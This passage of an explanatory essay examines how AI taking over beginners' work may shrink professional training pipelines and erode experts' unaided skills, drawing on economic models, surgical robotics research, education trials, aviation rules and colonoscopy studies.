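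The outcome depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, shared knowledge shrinks but settles at a positive level. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, there may be a tipping point below which shared knowledge falls to zero. With sufficiently accurate AI, it falls to zero from any starting level. The 4% figure follows from the mathematical form of the model, and nobody has measured whether real professions are above or below it.

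Total collapse also depends on strong assumptions. In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge, and knowing about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find that some shared knowledge survives if AI can generate new data of its own. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, and argues that adding older people would change its main results about stability.

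The risk should also be lower in professions that require a minimum amount of training. Acemoglu and colleagues give medicine as an example, because doctors cannot skip medical school even if AI improves. Programmers have no such minimum, and they ask and answer fewer questions on the website Stack Overflow now that they can ask AI. This decline fits the model, but it would matter little if the missing questions had already been answered.

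A summary by the MIT Stone Center derives a drastic policy from the model: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, which gives tailored advice or acts for its user, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A cap on medical AI would give today's patients worse advice to benefit later ones. Paying people to publish what they learn looks like a better remedy, since in the model more effective sharing always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

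### Replacing beginners or replacing experts

The pessimistic results hold only if AI replaces beginners, or their effort, while leaving something that only people can provide. In Ide's model, machines take over routine tasks but never the expert's part. If they took that over too, it would no longer matter whom beginners learnt from. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, AI replaces people's study of their own cases but not the general knowledge they produce in doing so.

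The optimistic result in Garicano and Rayo's model depends on AI making experts' skill more valuable. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, suggests that AI could turn small advantages in expert judgement into enormous value. If so, a graduate would produce far more than AI alone, and training would be worthwhile. Training is most likely to collapse when AI can almost match the graduate, but that is also when society loses least by having fewer graduates. If a graduate produces 1.1 times as much as AI alone, replacing her with AI loses about 9% of her output. That loss might be tolerable in contract review, but in medicine it could include the cases in which a doctor would have prevented a death.

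The number of experts can fall without becoming too low. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automation can lower output even when workers can borrow freely and employers take every benefit of training into account. In its model, young people choose between a job that needs no experience and a career in which pay rises with experience. Automating junior tasks lowers starting pay in the career and raises senior pay. Fewer people then choose the career, because they prefer to have their money sooner. If the automation is only just worth adopting, total output falls.

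Any policy that prevented this fall in output would make somebody worse off. Senior staff, for example, would lose a pay rise they received without having started on the lower junior wage. Highly productive automation raises output and everyone's welfare in the long run. Automating senior tasks makes the career more attractive because more of the pay comes early. Asriyan and colleagues also find that employment fell more in US industries where robots and software mainly affected junior work. This supports the idea that automating junior work shrinks an industry, but it doesn't show that employers there trained too few people.

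Premise 4 therefore needs evidence that training would benefit society by more than it costs, and that employers and trainees still cannot agree on it. The most convincing reason they cannot agree is that trainees are unable to pay, because this applies wherever training is expensive and beginners' work has lost its value.

### An illustration of a delayed shortage

A hypothetical profession needs 100 senior practitioners, and five retire each year. Training takes eight years, and half the trainees leave before finishing. Taking on ten trainees a year eventually produces five new seniors a year, just enough to replace those who retire.

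AI now does much of the beginners' work, and employers cut the intake to three a year. The number of seniors stays the same for eight years because people who started before the cut are still finishing their training. After that, only 1.5 trainees qualify each year while five seniors retire, so the number of seniors falls by 3.5 a year.

| Years since the cut | Seniors |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100 |
| 10 | 93 |
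| 18 | 65 |
| 28 | 30 |

If employers notice the shortage after ten years and immediately restore the intake to ten, the first of the extra trainees will not qualify until year 18. By then, the profession will be down to 65 seniors, and an intake of ten will only hold it at that level. To get back to 100 seniors over the following decade, the profession would need to produce 8.5 a year, which means taking on 17 trainees a year with far fewer people to teach them.

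Employers could reduce the shortage by persuading trainees to stay. If nobody left, an intake of five would be enough. Keeping trainees might be cheaper than recruiting more, particularly if they leave because their work has become dull or they see no future in it.

The cut would also be right if AI reduced the need for seniors fast enough. A profession that needed only 65 seniors after 18 years and 30 after 28 would have no shortage. But employers have to choose the intake eight years before they know how many seniors they will need.

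In the illustration, the number of trainees falls in the first year, even though the shortage does not show in the number of seniors for eight years, so the loss need not stay as hidden as Brookings fears. A professional body that collected intake and drop-out figures could see the shortage coming, though it might have no power to make employers hire trainees.

### The evidence on junior jobs

Several studies suggest that employers are hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), as reported by Ide, found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16% relative decline in employment for early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most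 exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

The gap can widen when employers cut these jobs or when young people's employment grows faster elsewhere, so a 19% gap does not mean that employers have cut 19% of them.

Other researchers have found less evidence of harm to workers. Ide, Johnston and Makridis report that younger workers gained jobs and pay after AI spread, although the Stanford researchers think the data may not be detailed enough to show the losses. De Souza found that AI in Brazil seemed to displace young administrative workers but help young production workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers used chatbots widely and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings.

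Remote work is a competing explanation for the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI involve computer work that people can also do from home, where beginners may learn less. Ide cites a study of a large US firm by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that young engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. An employer whose senior staff work from home might therefore stop hiring beginners even if AI did not exist. Comparing AI-exposed jobs done in an office with those done at home would help separate the two causes.

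Graduate unemployment is a poor test of whether professions are losing trainees. A graduate who would have become a junior analyst may take a job in a shop or at a smaller firm instead, so the profession loses a trainee while unemployment stays the same. Counting junior jobs is better, but it does not show who teaches the people in them or how many finish their training.

### Whether employers will adjust

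Employers can foresee a shortage of experts just as well as economists can. As senior experts become scarce, their pay rises, which gives employers a reason to train more people and gives young people a reason to apply. An employer that expects this can start training early and avoid paying the higher salaries.

Employers are most likely to pay for training where they can keep the people they train. A hospital system that employs most of the radiologists in a region gets back much of what it spends on training, whereas a small clinic in a city full of hospitals may lose every trainee to a competitor. A shortage of trained staff can make this problem worse, because rivals will pay more for them just when an employer most needs to keep them.

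Ide mentions press reports from 2026 that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. This could mean the market is working, because people the leading firms turn away still get trained. But it is also what his model predicts when automation moves beginners to weaker mentors. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to compare these graduates' skills some years later with those of people who trained at the leading firms.

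Employers may also train too few people because they misjudge what AI will do. A hospital that trusted the forecast about radiologists would have made this mistake. The mistake does not involve an externality, and subsidies would not correct it if the government believed the same forecast.

When training is held back because trainees cannot pay for it, the most direct remedy is to help them pay. Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after they qualify, or that governments could offer grants or loans. A lower-pay agreement puts the cost on the trainee, who benefits from the training, but it can also trap her with a bad employer. Grants avoid that risk and put the cost on taxpayers.

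Ide also lists taxes or limits on some uses of entry-level automation, and subsidies for junior posts that give access to good mentors. Reserving some work for juniors would have a similar purpose. Without the mentoring condition, a subsidy would also pay firms that hire juniors but don't train them. A tax on automation would also discourage firms from automating tasks that teach juniors nothing.

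## Apprenticeship when AI does the beginner's work

Employers have long trained juniors through apprenticeship, which has four parts:

- the learner does real tasks, so a client depends on the result
- an experienced practitioner supervises and can step in
- the learner finds out what they got right and wrong
- the learner takes on harder tasks, with less help, as they improve

Other kinds of training have only some of these parts. A classroom teacher gives feedback, but only on exercises. A simulator lets a trainee make a decision and see the result, but no patient can get hurt. Someone who watches an AI read scans sees many real cases but never commits to an answer, so they can't discover that they would have been wrong. Even a job with real tasks and a supervisor may teach little. A junior analyst who only passes an AI's report to a partner, for example, won't learn how to value a company.

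### Surgical trainees and robots

Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new machines, saw trainees lose chances to practise in hospitals that had bought surgical robots. A surgeon moves the robot's arms from a console, so the robot makes no decisions, but the case is relevant to AI because the robot lets an expert work without a trainee's help. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane spent two years comparing robotic surgery with open surgery. He watched hundreds of procedures at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at another 13, as he explained in The Conversation.

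*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes two prostate operations involving Kristen, a senior resident. In the open operation, she leads while the attending surgeon, the senior doctor, works beside her and then leaves her to close the wound. In the robotic operation six months later, he can do everything himself. He knows that she needs practice but would be slower and make more mistakes. She will be lucky to operate for 15 minutes out of four hours, and if she slips, he can take back control by tapping a screen, in front of everyone. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery.

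Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so by bending the rules. Beane calls this shadow learning. These trainees specialised in robotic surgery early, and their general training suffered. Beane says in a talk transcribed by Amara that they spent hundreds of extra hours on simulators and recordings. They also found ways to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy required supervision. Some urology residents did this by rotating into departments where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot than the residents did.

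These trainees chose their own methods, so the study cannot show that the methods made them competent. They may have succeeded because they were the most talented or determined. The study is stronger evidence that the approved training methods, which worked well in open surgery, failed most trainees in robotic surgery.

Beane also describes Callen Anthony's research at an investment bank that used algorithms to help value companies. Junior analysts pulled reports from the software and senior partners interpreted them, which saved the partners time and kept beginners' mistakes away from clients. One group ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. The work was slower and contained mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learnt the whole process. The group also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the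 same company that differed by billions of dollars.

### Keeping some work for juniors

An employer can set work aside for juniors even though AI or a senior would do it better. The employer first bears the burden of slower or poorer work, and may pass part of it on to clients. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that IBM announced it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. The announcement shows that a large employer thinks juniors are worth paying for, but it does not yet show that the recruits will become experts. IBM also moved the jobs away from coding and towards work with customers, so it is not preserving the work juniors used to do.

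The easy tasks that are safest for beginners to practise on are also the ones AI is most likely to do well. In the British opinion piece *Generative AI, Work and Apprenticeships*, Liogier (2026) expects routine analysis to disappear and apprentices to need judgement sooner. That would make it hard to start if, as the Dreyfus brothers thought, novices begin by following rules.

Catrinescu models a firm in which this has happened. AI covers some of the firm's tasks, and juniors do those with its help. Seniors do the uncovered tasks, which depend on know-how that nobody has written down. A junior can become a senior only by practising without AI, and the practice counts for less as AI covers more of the firm's tasks. The model's "pipeline index" compares the rate at which the firm forms seniors with the rate before AI. It multiplies three quantities, each measured relative to 2022:

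number of juniors × share of their work they do without AI × share of tasks that AI does not cover

In the main scenario for 2035, the firm has 96% as many juniors as in 2022. They do 43% of their work without AI, down from all of it, and the uncovered share of tasks is 87% of what it was. Multiplying these three figures gives an index of 0.36, so the firm produces about 36 seniors for every 100 it would have produced before. Nearly all of the fall comes from juniors handing work to AI, since the index would be 0.98 if they did everything unaided.

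The firm can raise the index by giving juniors a fifth of the uncovered tasks to do without AI.

| Model scenario | Pipeline index, 2035 | Work lost, 2035 | Work lost, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.36 | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| Main scenario, work reserved for juniors | 0.59 | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| More capable AI | 0 | 5.8% | 26.0% |
| More capable AI, work reserved for juniors | 0.31 | 5.2% | 9.6% |

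The losses are shares of the firm's "task mass", meaning all the work it has to do. Reserving work for juniors loses about 4% of task mass a year because they do the hard tasks less well. But a firm that reserves nothing also loses work once it runs short of seniors. In the main scenario, reserving work loses 2.6 percentage points more than reserving nothing in 2035, but 4.4 points less in 2050. With the more capable AI, reserving work already loses slightly less by 2035, because juniors would otherwise delegate everything and none would become seniors.

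A manager might still refuse to reserve work for beginners. Catrinescu assumes that managers discount the future at 33% a year, so a euro received in ten years is worth about four cents to them today.

These figures come from a model, and nobody has observed them in a firm. Catrinescu had to assume several inputs, including how fast AI takes over new tasks and how skilled a junior must be to count as a senior. Catrinescu also acknowledges that the least tested part of the paper is its central assumption, that people build such know-how through unaided practice which AI displaces. The index doesn't count anything juniors learn while using AI, so it is too pessimistic if they learn a good deal that way.

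### Showing the answer after the attempt

An AI tool can hide its answer until the learner has given their own. A trainee radiologist, for example, would record her reading of a scan before seeing the AI's, and the hospital would act only after comparing the two. This takes the hospital extra time, but the patient still benefits from the AI. Catrinescu's model cannot represent such a tool, because it treats work as either unaided practice or AI-assisted output. Catrinescu concedes that this assumption partly inflates the 4% cost, at least for tasks just beyond what AI covers.

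Seeing an answer first may stop people from noticing that they don't know it themselves. Catrinescu reports five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants in total. In one, people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI, but only 1% when AI advice appeared automatically. The researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, so the result may not hold for a tool that is usually right.

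The best-known trial of a tool with safeguards for learning took place in high-school mathematics. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils. One group practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. All three then took an exam without AI. Knowledge at Wharton gives these results relative to the control group:

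| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% better | About the same |

The safeguards prevented most or all of the harm but produced no lasting gain. Pupils who had done more than twice as well as the control group in practice did no better than that group once the AI was gone. An employer that judged trainees by their AI-assisted work could seriously misjudge what they had learnt. According to PsyPost, pupils with the ordinary chatbot copied out flawed answers without understanding them, and also misjudged how much they had learnt.

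That trial used GPT-4, and a larger one has since found a gain. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built AI tools for their own classes, which covered 7,200 students. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or wait a term. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.06–0.59), enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile.

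Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. But the instructors also offered extra practice, simulations and help outside office hours, and the trial was too small to separate the effects. Tools that require an attempt first can be hard to build. One instructor rewrote the instructions several times, and the chatbot still answered the discussion questions.

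Ordinary chatbots do not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half of them use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The gains lasted for students who had used AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them. This comparison is weak because the students chose how to use AI, and only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write for them.

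The fixed study time may help explain the good result. Students who saved time on writing could spend it on reading, because there was little else to do in the session. But an employee who saves time usually gets the next task. Employers who want the same benefit may therefore have to protect the time AI frees.

Evidence from working professionals is thinner. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not that of juniors. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to recognise what was worth learning from a draft. If so, juniors have a greater need for a tool that makes them write their own draft first, but researchers would have to test that on lawyers.

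### Routing tasks by training need

A hospital could use software to track which cases each trainee has seen and choose new ones for her. The software could send her an unusual fracture she has never seen and leave the types she has already mastered to the AI. The hospital would pay for the record-keeping and for slower work on the cases sent to trainees.

Tsim and colleagues propose a framework for medical training that sorts tasks by what the learner can already do. AI can take over a task that the learner knows nothing about yet. AI may assist with tasks within the learner's reach, but the learner has to do the reasoning. A more expert learner can work with AI on problems that neither could solve alone. Some tasks stay with the learner and a human teacher because they call for ethical or personal judgement or because using AI would reduce learning too much. A task can move between groups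 as the learner improves, so two residents on the same ward might have different access to the same tool.

The framework relies on somebody classifying each task correctly, and beginners often overestimate their ability. A supervisor could classify the tasks instead, but this would take more of their time. Tsim and colleagues offer predictions for others to test but do not report a trial of the framework.

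Routing should also take account of the consequences of a trainee's mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, lists features that matter when people and AI systems hand tasks to each other, including how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. A firm can correct a draft email, for example, but may be unable to reverse a financial trade. The best task for a beginner is one she finds difficult, where a supervisor can check her work and the firm can still fix her mistakes. Software that considered only speed and accuracy would probably give many such tasks to AI.

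### Paying seniors to teach

A surgeon paid by the operation earns 20% less per hour if letting a resident operate turns a four-hour operation into a five-hour one. The hospital could prevent this loss by paying for the extra hour. It could also set a minimum time for the resident at the console, so the surgeon does not have to choose between teaching and finishing early.

Beane found that employers almost never formally fund or manage learning on the job, although people acquire most job skills that way. The joint work at the investment bank suggests that juniors learn when seniors include them, but that the time required is a real burden. The people in that group chose to work together, however, and a partner who teaches only for a fee may do it badly. An employer would therefore do better to tie part of the payment to how well the junior later works without AI.

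Rousse and Scapini suggest an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which human mentors bring AI into a novice's training to build judgement without cutting the experience short. A mentor might ask a junior accountant to explain why an AI-generated forecast looks wrong before showing her the client's accounts. The proposal is exploratory, and they give no evidence about its results.

Mentors do not have to be senior. Some of the surgical residents took technical questions to experienced scrub technicians, who prepare the patient and pass the instruments. These technicians had watched thousands of procedures and, unlike the surgeon at the console, could see the whole patient.

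### Subsidies and licensing

A subsidy moves some of the cost of training to taxpayers, but it also pays for training that would have happened anyway. Suppose a government offers £10,000 for each junior post and employers claim it for 1,000 posts, 800 of which they would have created without it. Each of the 200 extra posts then costs the government £50,000. IBM's unsubsidised hiring plan suggests that employers would create some junior posts without a subsidy.

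A government could pay employers only after a trainee passed a test without AI, so that they could not collect the money for people who merely supervised software. But employers might then avoid trainees who looked likely to fail, and small firms might struggle to wait years for the money.

Licensing rules put the cost of training on employers and, through higher prices, on clients. The US mammography rule requires trainees to read 240 examinations under direct supervision, so a hospital that wants new readers has to leave that many for each trainee. This prevents one hospital from undercutting another by skipping the training. However, the number of cases read does not measure judgement. A hospital could meet the rule with 240 easy scans, so a regulator would also have to specify the mix of cases or test what the trainee had learnt. If a licensing body set the number too high, it would keep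 out capable people and make a shortage worse.

### Who bears the risk of beginners' mistakes

The hardest objection to apprenticeship is that if beginners can learn only from real consequences, their mistakes will harm some clients, who will gain little from the skill those beginners later develop. For example, a patient who needs only one operation in her life would be better off if surgeons practised on other people.

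Medicine reduces the risk by limiting how far a trainee's decisions affect the patient. In the open operation, the attending surgeon worked beside Kristen and could correct her before an error did much harm. The resident below her was allowed to do only the final stitches. Under the mammography rule, a supervisor confirms each trainee's diagnosis before it enters the records. Trainees learn of their mistakes, usually without harming a patient. Some risk remains, because supervisors miss things and some errors happen too fast to stop.

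These protections work only if trainees can get practice under them. The surgical residents who lacked practice with the robot went to departments where, as Beane notes, the senior surgeons were less able to spot lapses in the residents' work. Their patients bore the risk that supervision exists to prevent. A hospital that kept trainees away from every patient would pass that risk to the first patients they treated alone.

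Since everyone may one day need a surgeon, it seems fair to ask patients to accept a small risk from supervised trainees, provided that they know about it, can refuse, and receive compensation if they are harmed. It would be unfair to concentrate the risk on people who have no other choice of hospital.

AI strengthens the objection, because it may offer a patient something better than the beginner at no extra cost. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. A trainee reading alone would miss 12, and an AI would miss six. Letting the trainee decide alone would therefore leave six more women undiagnosed, which is hard to justify as education.

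An attempt-first tool avoids that. If the trainee commits to a reading before seeing the AI's, and the hospital recalls every woman either flags, it will miss at most six cancers, and fewer if the trainee catches any that the AI missed. The trainee still learns which cancers she would have missed, but the readings take longer and the hospital recalls more healthy women.

This works for a scan because the hospital can compare two readings before acting, but it doesn't work for a surgeon's cut or a conversation about whether to stop treatment, where the attempt itself affects the patient. Trainees need either a supervisor in the room or a simulation for these tasks.

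### Whether simulated consequences are enough

In a simulation, the employer pays for the equipment and the trainee's time, and no client bears any risk. A trainee who misses a cancer in a simulator can learn of the mistake in seconds instead of years. An instructor can also include many exceptions to the usual rule, which the trainee might otherwise see only once a year.

Beane nevertheless advises organisations to let learners struggle in "real (not simulated) work". The residents who succeeded in his own study used both simulators and live practice, so it is unclear from the study which of the two made the difference, or whether the simulator made the live practice safer.

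Results from education suggest that people can learn a lot when their mistakes harm no one else. Several instructors in the trial by Li, Bray and colleagues had students question AI-simulated clients or organisations and make decisions. Exam scores rose across the trial, but the exams tested applied science and mathematics, so the scores are weak evidence of how a student would treat an actual client.

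Learners can also study what happened to other people. Catrinescu mentions historians, who learn from centuries-old decisions by reconstructing what each person knew at the time. Programmers could use reports on past software failures in the same way. A teacher would stop the story before the outcome, ask the trainees what they would do, and then tell them what happened. But organisations mainly publish reports on failures that they survived and are willing to discuss. Public archives also don't cover a particular firm's clients or old computer systems, so the firm would have to keep its own records.

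Simulated and recorded cases are limited as training for judgement because somebody has already decided where the case begins and which facts to include. A trainee at a simulator also expects something to go wrong, and looks for it. On a ward, she may have to notice one odd detail after 40 ordinary patients, with no warning that this case is different. An instructor can imitate that by hiding a few difficult cases among hundreds of routine ones, but this takes many more hours of training. To test whether it works, a hospital could randomly assign some trainees to spend part of their live practice time in such sessions instead, and have supervisors who do not know which trainees had them assess everyone's next real cases.

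## Required practice without AI for experienced practitioners

An experienced radiologist has already learnt to read scans, and keeping that skill probably takes far less practice than acquiring it did. But she works without a supervisor, so any decline may go unnoticed.

An employer can require people to do a set amount of work without AI, or test how well they work without it. The US rule that a doctor must read 960 mammograms every two years is a practice requirement, and a doctor who reads them carelessly still meets it. A proficiency test would identify her but would not restore her skill. If most people keep a skill with little practice, testing everyone and retraining those who fail is cheaper than making everyone practise.

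### What pilots have to do

Airlines faced this problem decades before hospitals did, because autopilots fly most of a typical flight. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which warned that constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skills and that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload was low. The FAA gave fuller advice in a 2022 circular, *Flightpath Management*. Both documents are advisory, so airlines don't have to follow them.

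The FAA's binding rules set no minimum amount of hand-flying for airline pilots with passengers on board. A pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but can make them in an approved simulator. Under the standard rules, a captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and, every six months, either pass a check or complete simulator training. Since 2019, airlines have also had to make pilots practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, such as flying slowly and coping with unreliable speed readings.

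Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks doctors could learn from this system. He says in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* that pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, which slightly overstates the US rule because a captain can replace every other test with training. The comparison also leaves out that a pilot who flies by hand in calm weather can switch the autopilot back on with the passengers no worse off, while a doctor who misses a growth while working without AI may never find out.

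#### Which part of the skill fades

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They assessed the pilots' control of the aircraft separately from the thinking that manual flight requires.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

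The study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Mind-wandering may not have caused the poor performance, since a less conscientious pilot might both daydream more and prepare less. With only 16 pilots, the results are suggestive at best.

Still, the study suggests that employers should find out which part of a skill has faded before requiring practice. Landing by hand once a week would do little for a pilot who has forgotten how to track the aircraft's position. In a colonoscopy, a doctor still steers the instrument herself when she uses AI, so her ability to find polyps is more likely to fade than her steering. At the *Newsweek* summit that Tanner covered, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills doctors need to retain. Testing each component of a skill separately, as Casner and colleagues did, is one way to answer him.

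#### The Navy and the stars

The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation when satellite positioning made it seem obsolete. It began teaching the subject again in the 2015–16 academic year, saying that an enemy might hack or disable the satellite system.

A similar argument applies to surgeons who use robots. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026), an opinion piece by a training strategist at a healthcare provider, argues that surgeons should be able to finish an operation if the robot fails. It also points out that many health systems can't afford surgical robots. A surgeon who can operate only with one may therefore be unable to work at a poorer hospital, even if the robot never fails.

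The Navy's example has a weakness as a model for hospitals. An officer who learns to take sightings at an academy but never takes another will probably have forgotten much of the skill ten years later. To keep this skill as a backup, the Navy has to make officers practise at sea or test them from time to time.

### What health bodies and hospitals are doing

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York has one of the strictest. Its chief medical and information officer, Sam Amirfar, requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*.

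This proficiency condition should prevent never-skilling, because nobody could use the tool before learning the skill. But a doctor who met the condition in 2026 could lose the skill by 2030 without breaking the rule, unless the hospital tests her again. Applied literally, the rule would also forbid autonomous retinal screening, which is useful because clinic staff don't need to interpret retinal images themselves.

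Christine Nellemann, who chairs the Danish Council on Ethics, an advisory body, made a related demand in an interview with the newspaper Berlingske in November 2026. *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (Christensen, 2026) reports from the interview that she wants doctors to know their profession thoroughly so that they can take over when the technology fails. She compared AI to the calculator and the mobile phone, which made people worse at mental arithmetic and at remembering phone numbers. But most people got by without those skills, and Wachter told AAMC that he doesn't mind no longer being able to read a map. Nellemann's stronger point is about patient safety, though, as reported, she didn't say how doctors should stay in practice.

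Pedersen and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum meant to ensure that doctors use AI safely and effectively. Such training may help doctors notice an AI's mistakes. It can't by itself maintain a skill that fades through disuse, so a hospital would still need to arrange practice or testing afterwards.

Other proposals concern daily work. *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, an article on Sermo, a commercial website for doctors, suggests that doctors interpret some images without AI and, for others, form their own diagnosis before consulting it. In AAMC's article, Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, similarly advises, "Do the work first, consult AI second."

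Psychologists have found that people remember information better if they produced it than if they only read it, which is a reason to expect this order to help. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes this "generation effect" and warns that doctors who let AI write their notes may recall less about their patients. But the effect concerns memory for particular information. A doctor who commits to a diagnosis first may plausibly keep her diagnostic skill too, but researchers would have to test that over months or years.

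An opinion essay in Time, co-written by the technology executive Marc Benioff, proposes that instead of reporting a bleed, the AI should highlight part of the scan and prompt the doctor to check it carefully. She would then have to interpret that area herself, but she would get no practice at searching the scan because the AI would already have shown her where to look. The design therefore suits work where the hard part is deciding what an abnormality means, and it would do little for a doctor whose main task is finding polyps.

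None of these proposals comes with evidence that it prevents skill loss. Researchers could test them in a randomised trial of experienced doctors who all use AI. One group would hold regular sessions without it, a second would record a first opinion before seeing its output, and a third would carry on as usual. A year later, the researchers would test all the doctors without AI.

### Monitoring unaided performance

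Hospitals need a way to tell whether a doctor's skill has declined, and their existing systems may not be much help. AHRQ recommends that hospitals monitor AI by adding categories for it to their incident reports and giving staff a clear way to flag worrying output. This would show when AI contributes to harm. But if a doctor's unaided skill fell while the AI was working well, there might be no incident to report.

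An alternative is to switch the AI off from time to time and compare each doctor's results with their earlier ones, but chance variation makes this much less informative than it sounds. One experienced doctor in Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 36.1% of 216 procedures before using AI and in 28.5% of 260 procedures after it was withdrawn. Even with this many procedures, the fall could be due to chance. Another doctor's rate nearly doubled, from 14.3% to 27.7%, but that doctor did only 47 procedures in the later period.

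If one doctor's rate fell from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided procedures from before the fall and another 800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Few hospitals would collect that many before the decline caused harm. Pooling results from several doctors would give an answer sooner, but a steady average might hide one doctor who was getting worse.

The mix of patients also affects how often a doctor finds polyps. In the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors found polyps in 50% of patients under surveillance because of an earlier polyp or cancer, but in 27% of those who came with symptoms. A doctor whose hospital gave her fewer surveillance patients would appear to have lost skill.

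A set of archived cases avoids most of these problems, because every doctor sees the same cases and the examiner knows the answers. The set can also contain a much higher proportion of abnormal cases than ordinary work does. If six women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a radiologist has to read about 6,700 scans to see 40 cancers, whereas an examiner can put 40 in a set of 100. Wachter suggests building AI tools that periodically test or coach their users instead of only giving answers. Such a tool could add an old scan to a radiologist's list, hide its own reading and tell her afterwards how she did.

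### What practice costs patients

A hospital that switches AI off to keep its doctors in practice may find less disease while it is off. Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟*, an Arabic-language news article, cites a review of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by about a fifth and cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed by about 55%. It also reports a later result from the Swedish mammography trial, where screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% with the standard two readings. At those rates, a programme returning to standard reading would miss 67 more of every 1,000 cancers.

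Suppose a department does 10,000 colonoscopies a year. Its doctors find an adenoma in 30% of procedures with AI and 25% without it. If they never practised without AI, their unaided rate would drop to 20%. The department reserves 5% of its procedures for unaided practice, and the AI is unavailable for another 1%.

| Effect of the practice | Procedures | Change in detection rate | Patients with an adenoma found |
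|---|---|---|---|
| AI switched off for practice | 500 | −5 points | 25 fewer |
| Better performance when AI is unavailable | 100 | +5 points | 5 more |

On these figures, the practice does more harm than good. The benefit would equal the harm only if the AI were unavailable as often as the doctors practised without it, or if much less practice were enough. Preparing for breakdowns is therefore a weak reason for practising without AI on live patients, at least where AI clearly helps and rarely fails.

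The calculation changes if practice without AI also makes doctors better when the AI is on, for example because they notice growths that it misses. An improvement of about a quarter of a percentage point in the remaining 9,400 procedures would be enough for the benefits of practice to outweigh the losses. The colonoscopy studies did not test whether practice has this effect, and its size is what a hospital most needs to know before it adopts AI-free sessions.

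How much patients lose when doctors practise without AI also depends on the doctors' experience. In the Norwegian trial, only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, so switching it off may have made no difference to the experienced doctors' patients. But in a Danish study reported by AAMC, AI raised experienced doctors' detection rate by more than 12% and did not significantly help inexperienced ones. A hospital therefore has to measure how much each group gains from the tool before deciding that its senior doctors are the safest people to work without it.

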